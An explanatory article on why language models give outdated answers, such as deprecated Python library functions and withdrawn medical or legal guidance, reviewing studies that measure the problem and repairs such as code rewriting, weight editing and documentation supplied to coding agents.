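# Deprecated software functions and outdated professional guidance in the answers of language models

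## How a model comes to repeat guidance that has been withdrawn

A language model learns from a large collection of text, so it can repeat advice that was right when it was written but is wrong by the time a user asks. In February 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland asked ChatGPT common questions about breast cancer screening, according to the Fischell Institute's *UM School of Medicine Study Finds ChatGPT Helpful for Breast Cancer Screening*. One was "Do I need to plan my mammogram around my COVID vaccination?" (Medical Xpress, 2023). ChatGPT's answer was out of date. Doctors had at first told women to wait four to six weeks after the shot, because the vaccine can swell lymph nodes in the armpit and swollen nodes can look like a sign of cancer on the scan. That advice changed in February 2022, as the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *ChatGPT Could Help Answer Health Questions,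 Per Study* explains, and the guidelines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention endorses do not recommend waiting.

A stale answer is one that was right at an earlier date but is no longer right at the date that matters to the user. For example, a model might suggest torch.lstsq to a programmer, though PyTorch has since removed that function, or tell a German tenant a rule of tenancy law that parliament has since amended.

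### Training text and the knowledge cutoff

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in passages of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next more probable. A statement that appears in thousands of places affects the weights thousands of times, and no step in this procedure checks whether the statement still holds. Further training turns the model into an assistant, and the weights then stay fixed until the developer releases another version. What the model can state from its weights alone, without a document or search tool, is called its parametric knowledge.

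Developers describe their training data only in general terms. Anthropic describes the training data of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources, such as synthetic text generated by other models. A newer model could in principle learn outdated statements from an older model's synthetic text, even if every human author had stopped making them.

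The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. People always use a model some time after its cutoff. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and an earliest retirement date of 9 June 2027. The model was more than four months out of date at release and will be at least sixteen months out of date when it retires. Cutoffs can also differ widely between models from the same company. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026, with a warning that answers about later events may not be accurate.

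A single cutoff date is a simplification. Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which are the same for Claude Fable 5. The two can differ because people keep writing about an event for years. When a guideline appears a month before the training data cutoff, the data contains little about it, perhaps a press release and a few news items, but includes textbooks that teach the guideline it replaced.

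### Inherited testimony

In philosophy, testimony occurs whenever one person tells another something, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* includes history, science and politics among the things people learn this way. A model's statement about mammograms rests on second-hand testimony, because the model has examined no patients. It reproduces a pattern in what doctors, journalists and patients wrote, and many of them were right at the time.

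Guidance can lose its force after it is written, and philosophers call a later fact that cancels a reason to believe something a defeater. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives an example in which someone reasonably believes that a bowl marked "sugar" holds sugar until their coffee tastes of salt. John Pollock, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes, separated rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe the opposite, from undercutting defeaters, which only break the link between the evidence and the conclusion. A new guideline that tells women not to wait rebuts one that told them to wait. If a medical society withdraws a recommendation without replacing it, the withdrawal is an undercutting defeater. The old page no longer counts as a reason to believe the advice, though the advice might still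 be sound. The vocabulary arguably came from law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, H. L. A. Hart borrowed "defeasibility" from property law to describe contracts that have every required element but still fail because of fraud or incapacity.

A defeater, or reason to give up a belief, has no effect on someone who never learns of it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a biology teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because the school board requires it. The pupils never hear the teacher's doubts, and Lackey argues that they come to know what they are taught. Critics reply that pupils who take such a teacher's word do not know it. The teacher's doubts are mistaken, so the pupils lose nothing by not hearing them. But when guidance has been withdrawn, someone who learns the guidance and not the withdrawal misses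 a correction.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a text-trained model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Reynolds expects training to preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the details of particular statements, such as who made them, where, and what later defeated them. This prediction rests on a philosophical argument, not a measurement, but it is plausible for withdrawals because the notice usually sits in a different document from the statement it cancels.

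Philosophers disagree about whether the model itself testifies. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it cannot, because speakers must answer for what they assert and nobody can hold a machine responsible. Christopher Green disagrees, using the example of an automated call from a credit card company about suspicious charges. The customer learns from the recording just what a human caller would have conveyed, so Green sees no use in a separate category for it. Other papers take positions in between. *AI assertion* sets two conditions, that the system's outputs have the function of describing things and that the people who deal with it can sanction it, and finds that a model without fine-tuning fails the first. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) calls chatbots "proto-asserters". According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), most people in ordinary conversation already treat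 the answers as testimony, and the products invite this by apologising and correcting themselves.

The dispute has one practical consequence for outdated answers. A doctor who learns that last year's advice was wrong can call the patient, but a model's old answer stays in the chat window, and no one in the conversation has taken on a duty to retract it.

### Why the old answer comes out

Sometimes the guidance changed after the model's training cutoff. This probably explains the mammogram answer. The advice changed in February 2022, and when ChatGPT gave the answer, OpenAI was warning users that it had limited knowledge of the world after 2021. Such a model has learned only the old version, so rewording the question cannot produce the new one. The model has to get it from further training or from a document.

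A model can repeat withdrawn guidance even when the change came before its training cutoff, because its training data contains much more of the older text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) give the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, when the tax code it learned is in effect that of 2022. They define the effective cutoff as the date of the version of a text that the model matches most closely. To estimate it, they measure the model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts the words, on successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff for that resource.

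The two dates differ partly because developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies web pages at intervals, and a new crawl includes many old pages and old copies of pages. Developers also try to delete duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ in a few words, so several old versions of an article can remain alongside the current one. In medicine, there may be a further reason. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) suggest as one plausible explanation that established guidelines have more citations than new ones and so have more influence on the model's weights.

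It also happens that the model has learned both versions and produces the wrong one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict and define it by two conditions. Let *q* be a question, *c* a cue about the date such as "As of 2024", and *P* the probability that the model gives to an answer. Then

*P*(old | *q*) > *P*(new | *q*), and *P*(new | *q*, *c*) ≫ *P*(old | *q*, *c*).

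The old answer is more probable without the cue, but the new one is far more probable with it. A case counts only if the model gives the new answer a reasonable probability when the cue is present, because otherwise the model may simply lack the new fact. The cases tested concern office holders, such as heads of state and chief executives, and a clinical recommendation with conditions and exceptions may well fit the definition less neatly. The definition is still useful because it provides a way to test whether a model has learned the newer answer but doesn't give it by default. It also limits the broader claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that models treat all their training data as contemporaneous. If a date in the question can bring out the newer answer, the weights must contain some association between facts and times, even if the model uses it poorly by default.

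Older guidance is sometimes the right answer. A programmer whose project still runs on an older release of a library needs the function that existed in that release. A lawyer with a dispute about events in 2019 may need the statute as it stood then. The right answer depends on the as-of date, the date whose rules govern the question, and users often leave it out because it seems obvious to them.

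Whatever the cause, the user sees an outdated answer stated confidently, but the remedies differ. Including a date or version number in the question may be enough if the model has learned both versions, but it won't help if the model has never seen the new one.

### Stale and fabricated answers

Unlike a stale answer, a fabricated one, such as an invented function or court case, was never correct. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by comparing a model's answer with a dated record of everyone who has held a given post. Their examples come from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for which they use a training cutoff of September 2022. For the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, who held the office at the cutoff; Josh Shapiro had since replaced him. For the owner of the computer maker Dynabook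 in 2020, it named Toshiba, although Sharp had taken over well before the cutoff. Both answers are stale, but only the first can be explained by a change after the cutoff. For the coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the model gave a name that matched no coach in the record, which marks the answer as fabricated.

For that last type, Elbadry and colleagues caution that a failed match does not prove the model invented the name, because the record may have a gap. Similarly, nobody can call a dosage or a filing deadline fabricated without checking earlier versions of the rule.

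A person who checks a model's answer is more likely to catch an invention than outdated guidance. An invented function fails the first time the program calls it, and an invented case appears in no law report, but a stale answer has a real source behind it, often one from a respected body. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the danger in cancer care, where a model can support an outdated treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards, making the error harder to notice.

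### How each field announces a withdrawal

Software has the most explicit system for withdrawing guidance. A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of named functions that programs call to use it. When the makers want to drop a function, they first mark it as deprecated, which means that it still works but new code should not use it. In a later version they remove it, and any program that calls it fails. They announce both steps in the changelog (the list of changes that comes with each release) and usually in the documentation. Often the library also prints a warning when a program calls the deprecated function. A coding agent, which is a model that runs its own code in a loop and reads the output, can see that warning, but a model that only writes the code cannot. The warning also doesn't change old tutorials and forum answers, which still recommend the function.

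In medicine, the issuing body normally publishes a revised guideline, and the previous one stays in the journals and archives. Guan and colleagues had to reconstruct many of the version histories themselves, partly because a current guideline may not mention all the earlier ones. Many revisions narrow a recommendation rather than reverse it, so the old sentence remains true of some patients and is awkward to mark as wrong. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists several standard treatments that medical bodies later withdrew or narrowed, including routine beta-blockers after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pump normally, and vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures.

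Legislatures amend and repeal statutes, and an amending act is often written as a list of edits, such as replacing certain words in a section. In that case neither the old statute nor the amending act gives the current rule, and the reader needs a consolidated text that merges them. The act may also take effect months after it passes, or leave older contracts under the older rule.

A court overrules a decision by saying so in a later one. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Nothing in the text of the *Chevron* opinion shows that it was overruled, and forty years of judgments and textbooks cite it as good law. American lawyers therefore look up a case in a citator, a database that shows how later courts have treated it.

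### Looking the answer up

The natural fix is to fetch the notice when the user asks a question, which is what retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does. The system searches a collection of documents for the passages that best match the question and adds them to the model's input, along with the question, before the model answers. The model doesn't need to be retrained, so a clinic that replaces a guideline in the collection can, in principle, update the answers the same day.

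A retrieved passage may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is called a knowledge conflict, and the model's answer may follow either one. The passage may also be out of date. A search that ranks documents by how well they match the question won't necessarily rank the current version of a guideline above the old one, because the two use nearly the same words.

Ahmed and colleagues say that a document can support an answer only if the date of the question falls within the period when the document is valid. The date printed on the document shows roughly when that period began. The period ends with a later decision by somebody else, which the document does not record unless its publisher goes back and marks it.

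## Deprecated functions in eight Python libraries

PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, has had three names for the function that solves least-squares problems, such as fitting a straight line to data. Its developers deprecated the first, torch.gels, in favour of torch.lstsq in version 1.2 (August 2019). They then deprecated torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq in version 1.9 (June 2021). Old names stay in public code long after such a change because most projects are slow to update their calls.

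Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often models still call deprecated functions. They used the documentation and changelogs of eight popular Python libraries, starting with versions from January 2019, to list each deprecated function with its replacement, then searched public repositories for code that called either one. This left 145 pairs, with 9,022 code samples that call the deprecated function and 19,103 that call its replacement. They turned each of these 28,125 samples into a prompt by cutting it off just before the line with the call, and had a model write the next line, as an editor's autocomplete would.

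They tested seven models. Six were open models for code with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters: three sizes of Salesforce's CodeGen, plus DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2 and Meta's CodeLlama. The seventh was the January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All of them are old by now, so their error rates don't show what a programmer should expect today, but the method and the explanation are less dated.

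### Two measures

Wang and colleagues call a completion plausible if it calls either function of the pair, because the model has then at least found the right operation. Let *N* be the number of prompts, *D* the number of completions with the deprecated function and *R* the number with its replacement. The two measures are

plausible share = (*D* + *R*) / *N*

deprecated share = *D* / (*D* + *R*).

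Counting deprecated calls alone would flatter a model that rarely finds the right operation at all.

CodeLlama-7b's deprecated share of 34.2% is a fraction of its plausible completions. As a fraction of all prompts, it is only about 8%. On the 9,022 prompts from old code, 21.6% of completions (about 1,949) were plausible, and 86.9% of those (about 1,694) used the deprecated function. On the 19,103 prompts from new code, 24.3% (about 4,642) were plausible, and 12.1% of those (about 562) used the deprecated function. Together, that is about 2,256 deprecated calls among about 6,591 plausible completions.

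The remaining three quarters of the completions called something else. Some of these may have been good alternatives, and some may have been deprecated functions from outside the pair, which the 8% does not include.

Later papers have blurred the difference between plausible completions and all completions. Wang and colleagues found that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's plausible completions used the deprecated function of the pair. Only 13.2% of its completions were plausible, so it used the deprecated function on about 5% of the prompts. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites Wang and colleagues as finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API predictions are deprecated.

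Across the seven models, the deprecated share ranged from 25% to 38%. It did not fall with model size. CodeGen's share rose from 24.9% in the smallest version to 34.2% in the largest, and much of the rise came from the prompts taken from old code.

### The effect of old surrounding code

Whether a completion used a deprecated function depended far more on the code before the call than on the choice of model. When that code came from a project that used the old function, 70% to 90% of plausible completions were deprecated, compared with 9% to 18% when the project had already switched.

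The overall figures therefore depend on the mix of prompts. If Wang and colleagues had used equal numbers of old and new pieces of code, CodeLlama's deprecated share would have been about 47% instead of 34%.

Some of the deprecated completions in old code may also have been right for the project, since the scoring did not account for which version of the library the project had installed. The 9% to 18% rate is probably the better estimate of how often these models gave an outdated answer, because it comes from code where the programmer had already moved to the new function, which makes a deprecated completion harder to excuse.

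To find out what cues the models were using, Wang and colleagues collected the names of variables and functions that appear around each old function and around its replacement. On average, 27% of the distinct names around a pair appeared in both groups. Old and new code therefore use largely different names, and a model can often use them to distinguish old code from new.

They also examined the probabilities behind the completions in the six open models. After each prompt *x*, they fed in the old function's name one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), noted the probability that the model had given to each token, and added up the logarithms:

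log *P*(name | *x*) = Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁).

They did the same with the new name and compared the two sums over all prompts with a paired t-test. In every model, the old names scored significantly higher after old code and the new names after new code. Such a sum favours short names, and torch.lstsq is shorter than torch.linalg.lstsq, but length can't explain why the result reverses when the surrounding code changes. The models had evidently learned many of the new names but still wrote the old ones after old code. This resembles the conflict that Hossain and colleagues describe for office holders, where a date in the question plays the role that the surrounding code plays here.

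If surroundings decide the matter, a bare rename should be the hardest kind of change. In PyTorch 1.9, the developers moved many linear algebra functions from torch to torch.linalg and left the parameters as they were. A programmer prepares the data in the same way for either function, so the lines before the call contain little that points to the new name. When a replacement takes different inputs, the preparation differs too. Wang and colleagues checked this by computing the overlap in names for each library:

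| Library | Pairs | Prompts from old code | Prompts from new code | Overlap in names | Deprecated share, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 29 | 100 | 63 | 0.672 | 40–100% |
| Pandas | 10 | 69 | 69 | 0.193 | 30–80% |
| PyTorch | 21 | 4,726 | 6,406 | 0.126 | 50–70% |
| SciPy | 4 | 245 | 1,458 | 0.094 | 30–50% |
| TensorFlow | 57 | 1,491 | 4,830 | 0.078 | under 25% |
| scikit-learn | 18 | 985 | 1,197 | 0.060 | under 20% |
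| NumPy | 3 | 567 | 2,988 | 0.056 | under 20% |
| seaborn | 3 | 904 | 1,329 | 0.054 | 20–60% |

The deprecated share tends to rise with the overlap, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because seaborn has the least overlap but a fairly high share, and the figures for Transformers and Pandas are each based on fewer than 200 prompts. PyTorch supplies 40% of all the prompts, so its renames strongly affect the overall results.

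### Two repairs that leave the model alone

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting a completion after the model has written it. Both start by checking the completion against a list of deprecated functions and their replacements.

ReplaceAPI cuts the completion off where the deprecated name begins, puts in the new name and lets the model continue, so that it writes arguments to fit the new function. InsertPrompt adds a comment to the code with an instruction to use the new function instead of the old one, then has the model write the line again. The tests used only prompts on which the model had given the deprecated function. These prompts all came from new code, because there the original programmer's line serves as the right answer.

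With ReplaceAPI, between 85% and nearly 100% of the corrected lines called the new function, depending on the model, but only 31% to 48% matched the programmer's line exactly. An inexact match can still be correct code, but many of the differences were wrong arguments or wrong return values. The substitution can also lead the model to call the wrong function. CodeGen-2b had written tf.saved_model.loader.load, a deprecated TensorFlow function. ReplaceAPI replaced it with tf.saved_model.load, but the model then continued with "_meta_graph_def", which produced a call to the wrong function.

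InsertPrompt's results varied much more between models. It produced the new function in 26% of cases for the smallest CodeGen and in 97% for GPT-3.5, though only 20.5% of GPT-3.5's lines matched exactly. Unlike ReplaceAPI, it works on models that users can reach only through a company's service. ReplaceAPI has to intervene while the model is writing, which Wang and colleagues could not do with GPT-3.5.

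### Later models and stated versions

Later researchers have mostly studied the broader question of whether a model can write code for a library version that the user names. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems written by hand, each about a documented change in one of 26 libraries. The prompt states the version, and the model's code must pass hidden tests when run with that version. In one problem, the user wants a violin plot from seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o mini used the old parameter `bw` instead of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, which that version uses.

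The best models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Changes in what a function does were the easiest, and newly added features were the hardest. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering gave mixed results, and o1 fell from 51% to 41%. Running the code helped most. When Misra and colleagues gave a model the error message from a failed visible test and let it try again, GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5% to 63.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 44.2% to 70.4%. Some of that gain may be inflated, because a test's error message can include the name of the replacement, as it does in the seaborn problem. Supplying the documentation helped less, raising GPT-4.1's score by about ten points.

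A program that calls a deprecated function still runs, so error messages don't help. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested methods on selected tasks, each with a current function and at least one deprecated alternative that still works. On the tasks that involve moving code to a new environment, the method that scored best when only the current function counted as correct passed 50%. It passed 80% when deprecated functions also counted. A project that relies on its tests alone would miss that difference until the library removes the deprecated function.

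*GitChameleon 2.0* has no comparison group of problems about functions that never changed, so part of the 50% failure rate must be ordinary programming mistakes. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *LibEvoBench*. They traced more than 16,000 functions through 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy and divided them into stable functions, which stayed the same, and evolving ones, which the developers added, removed or altered. The models had to complete real code, name a function from its description, and recall a function's full list of parameters, all without tools or extended reasoning.

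The newest model in the test, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, scored 92.3% on stable functions and 86.1% on evolving ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% and 82.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.8% and 78.5%. The gap was larger for more recent releases.

Function names from another version have become rare, making up about 1% or less of these three models' answers. That figure doesn't fully answer the question Wang and colleagues asked, because Cipollone and colleagues count a function as present for as long as the library documents it. If a model picks a deprecated function that is still documented, they record the answer as a wrong choice of function, not an outdated one. When GPT-5.5 completed real PyTorch code that called for an evolving function, with a description and the version supplied, it picked some other existing function in only 5.1% of cases. That share covers wrong choices of every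 kind, so deprecated functions that are still documented can account for at most 5.1% of cases.

Outdated parameters have lasted longer than outdated names. When these three models had to list all of a function's parameters, 4% to 10% of those they listed belonged to a different version. The share was under 3% in actual code, partly because a model can leave out parameters it has lower confidence in. This reduces visible mistakes, but the model may also omit something the call needs.

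GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 both show the gap, even though every library version in the test is older than their knowledge cutoffs (December 2025 and August 2025, respectively). Cipollone and colleagues attribute the gap to how little code people had written for the newest versions by the time of training.

Stating the version in the prompt made almost no difference. Accuracy on evolving PyTorch functions rose by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and did not rise for Sonnet 4.6. With extended reasoning, the gains were 2.5 and 1.7 points, respectively. Cipollone and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool and 16,444 prompts that all stated the version, but the model never used the tool. A coding agent may therefore fail to look up the current function even when it can, because a familiar name gives no sign that it needs checking.

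### Whole libraries, and questions that name them

Sometimes an entire library falls out of use. In *Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?*, a 2026 conference paper, Lin, Liu and Bao gave five models 667 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow whose accepted answers rely on one of 20 obsolete Python libraries. They asked for code that was "secure, popular, and up-to-date". Their main measure resembles the deprecated share but counts replacements instead. Among answers that used either the old library or a recognised replacement, the share that used the replacement ranged from 69% for Qwen-Plus to 78% for GPT-4o.

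For libraries unmaintained for years, the share was 86% to 96%. For libraries that were still maintained but had a safer or more popular alternative, it was 52% to 62%. The second range depends partly on the definition used. GPT-4o replaced pytz, a time zone library, with an alternative in only 3% of cases, but pytz still works and many projects depend on it. Few people would consider using it an error in the same sense as calling a removed function.

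Naming the old library in the question made the models less likely to use the newer one, much as old surrounding code did. GPT-4o used the newer library in 85% of the relevant answers when the question described only what the program should do, but in 66% when it named the old library. For Qwen-Plus, the share fell from 82% to 48%. Some users who name the old library may have good reason to stay with it, but others name it because they don't know there is a better one, and this makes them more likely to get an outdated answer. Telling the models that the library was deprecated, or suggesting alternatives, improved the results for all five.

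### Functions too new for the project

When a project uses an older version of a library, a model can also make the opposite mistake and call a function that the version does not have yet. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which Python projects list the libraries they need, and found that a large fraction of the projects that fix an exact version were well behind the latest release.

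*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much the library version matters. Its test, VersionExec, consists of 316 programming tasks, run with both older and newer versions of the same libraries. When the prompt contained no information about the environment, Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed 41.4% of the tasks with the newer versions and 31.5% with the older ones. Both sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS also scored about ten percentage points lower with the older versions.

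That ten-point difference in pass rates doesn't measure how many functions were too new for the older versions. An older version can also break a program by returning a slightly different result from the same function, and most failures across the test came from wrong results rather than missing names. Still, code that the models wrote without guidance clearly worked better with the newer versions.

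Adding the library's name and version to the prompt recovered about two points of the loss for GPT-OSS and nearly four for Kimi-K2.5. Le-Anh and colleagues did somewhat better by retrieving the installed library's source code, which brought Kimi-K2.5 to 37.7% on the older versions.

This result differs from that of *LibEvoBench*, where models did worse on recent releases, because the two tests measure different things. Cipollone and colleagues ask about particular functions that changed, and little existing code uses the latest of these. Le-Anh and colleagues let the model solve a task in any way, and it probably writes for whichever version was most common in its training data. A project may use an older or newer version than that, so always telling the model to use the latest functions would correct the code for some projects and break it for others.

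### Changing what the model has learned

All the repairs so far leave the model's weights unchanged, so it keeps producing the old name and something else has to correct it. Lin, Yu and colleagues ran the most thorough test covered here of editing the weights instead. They reused the 145 pairs from Wang and colleagues and looked for prompts on which a model gave the deprecated function in all three attempts. They found between 905 and 1,401 such prompts for each of three small open models (Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeGemma and DeepSeek-Coder). For the first two, all of these functions were already deprecated before the model's training cutoff.

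They compared ten editing methods. Four of these treat a fact as a link between a subject and an object, such as a country and its president, and change the weights that store the link. These four worked poorly on code, producing the new function in fewer than 10% of cases. A function call depends on many lines of varied context and has no single subject to attach the new name to.

The most effective method, AdaLoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, with more of them in the layers that matter most for the task. After the edit, the models gave the new function on at least 98% of the prompts they had been trained on. But on unrelated code, they made the same call as before the edit only about half the time.

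Lin, Yu and colleagues therefore restricted the edit to certain layers. For each layer *i*, with *n* adjustable weights *w*, they computed

*S*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢⱼ)²,

where *L* is the model's error in predicting the new function's name. A high score means that small changes in that layer have a large effect on the prediction. Layers that scored high for every function presumably hold general knowledge of code, so they left those alone and edited only the layers that scored high for the function in question. They call this version AdaLoRA-L. The table compares both with ReplaceAPI and gives the range over the three models:

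| Result | AdaLoRA | AdaLoRA-L | ReplaceAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New function, on the prompts used for the edit | 98–99% | 98–99% | 98% |
| New function, on reworded versions of those prompts | 79–94% | 82–93% | 66–84% |
| New function, in different code | 58–74% | 74–84% | 97–98% |
| Whole line correct, in different code | 8–14% | 10–21% | 14–23% |
| Same call as before, in unrelated code | 49–55% | 80–88% | 86–99% |

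AdaLoRA-L did far less damage, and the models' scores on a general programming test hardly changed. In code that the model had not seen during the edit, which is what a programmer would be writing, ReplaceAPI was slightly ahead on whole lines and well ahead on the name of the function. Lin, Yu and colleagues also argue that AdaLoRA-L gets a function's arguments right more often than ReplaceAPI. That holds for the prompts used in the edit, where 64% to 92% of its lines were fully correct against 13% to 23% for ReplaceAPI, but the edit had trained the model on exactly those lines. The remaining advantage of editing is speed. An edit takes about four seconds and only has to happen once, while ReplaceAPI took about twice as long per completion because the model has to write part of the line again. Editing requires access to the weights, so users of a closed model have to wait for the company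 to do it.

Further training on many changes at once has had mixed results. Lin, Yu and colleagues report that lightweight training of this kind raised the pass rate by at most 6% on CodeUpdateArena, a test built on invented changes to real functions. In a later study, ReCode, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it the right one, did substantially better on the same test. Invented changes make the task cleaner than it is in practice, because the new form is absent from the model's earlier training data and no large body of real code conflicts with what the model is being taught.

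Companies also retrain on newer data whenever they build a new model, and *LibEvoBench* gives some idea of the effect. GPT-4.1 scored 12.6 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.2 points lower. Newer data can't explain all of this improvement, because GPT-5.5 is also better in many other respects. The problem also returns with each new library release, which adds functions that almost nobody has used yet.

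## Coding assistants given current documentation

The makers of a library usually cannot retrain the models that programmers use, but they can give coding agents current documentation. In early 2026, Google and Vercel each tested this on their own software, and their best setups passed more than 95% of the tasks. But in a university study of 11 models that year, about four in ten attempts either ignored the change to the library or did not run, even with the full documentation in the prompt.

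### Google's test of its own SDK

A software development kit (SDK) is the library that a company supplies for writing programs that use its service. Google released google-generativeai, an SDK for its language models, in May 2023. It later deprecated that SDK in favour of google-genai, released in February 2025, but its models kept writing code for the old one. Mark McDonald of Google DeepMind shows an example in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a conference talk from June 2026. When asked for Python code to connect to the Gemini API, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code that imported the old SDK and called gemini-pro, a model that Google had already shut down, so the code failed the first time the user ran it.

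A model learns about its maker's products mostly from text written before its knowledge cutoff, just as it learns about other companies' products. McDonald estimates that a model is released six to twelve months after its cutoff, and developers often reuse the training data for the next generation. Engineers were still writing the old SDK when Google launched it alongside its PaLM 2 model, so the training data could not contain any code that used it. Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 were the first models whose training data included much of that code. Two months after Gemini 2.0 came out, Google released the SDK's replacement. McDonald expected models to learn the new SDK from about early 2026, but by then Google had launched another interface, the Interactions API.

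Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, tested a "skill", a file of instructions that a model can open when a task calls for it. The skill lists the current models and SDKs, gives a short code sample for each SDK and links to the documentation, which the model could fetch with a second tool. They ran 117 prompts with and without the skill, each asking for Python or TypeScript code, for example to build a chatbot or process a document. A prompt counted as failed if the code used an old SDK, so a pass means that the model chose the right library, whether or not the program worked.

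| Model | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (tested later) | 70.9% | 93.2% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro also passed only 6.8% without help. Schmid and McDonald attribute the 2.5 models' poor results to weaker reasoning. They don't report how often each model opened the skill, so a low score could mean the model never read the instructions or read them and still wrote the old code.

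Too much documentation also lowered some models' scores. An early version of the skill gave models links to Google's full API specification, in files of more than 80,000 tokens each. When the team removed those links, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 53.8% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 96.6% to 99.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell by less than two points.

The prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed included some that named Gemini 2.0, a model that appears in the training data mostly alongside the old SDK. All the models failed on a question from a user whose Python program received long answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash in pieces. That user already had working code, quite possibly written with the old SDK, so an answer for the old SDK might have been what they needed, but the test can't allow for that.

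Gemini 3.5 Flash did far better without help, partly because its training data was more recent and partly because Google had begun training its models on examples that use the new SDK. McDonald points out that the second method doesn't help anyone outside Google.

### How an agent gets to see the documentation

Anthropic introduced skills in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, and other companies soon adopted them. At the start of a session, the agent receives only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill according to Google Cloud's *Agent skills*. It receives the rest only if it opens the skill, which adds about 1,500 tokens for Google's skill.

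The agent therefore decides whether to open a skill based on the description, the task and whatever else it has read. Improving the instructions inside a skill doesn't make the agent more likely to open it. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of public skills in which 26.4% had no description. The paper also calculates that if a job needs four skills and the agent opens each with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it opens all four with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

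The older method is an instruction file called AGENTS.md, kept in the project's main folder, which goes into the agent's context at the start of every session. (Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md instead.) The agent doesn't have to open the file, but the text takes up space in every request, even when it is irrelevant. Google had tried this before it wrote the skill. Its instructions worked well, McDonald says, but they ran to almost 6,000 tokens, and hardly any users found the file and copied it into their projects.

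### Vercel's test on Next.js 16

Vercel maintains Next.js, a JavaScript framework for building websites. Version 16 includes functions, such as connection() and forbidden(), that were missing from the training data of the models available in January 2026. An agent without knowledge of them tends to write incorrect code or fall back on older patterns. For *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, published that month, Vercel gave an agent tasks that needed these functions, then checked whether the resulting project built, passed a lint (an automatic check for common mistakes) and behaved correctly in tests.

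| What the agent had | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| A skill it could open | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| The skill, with an instruction to open it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

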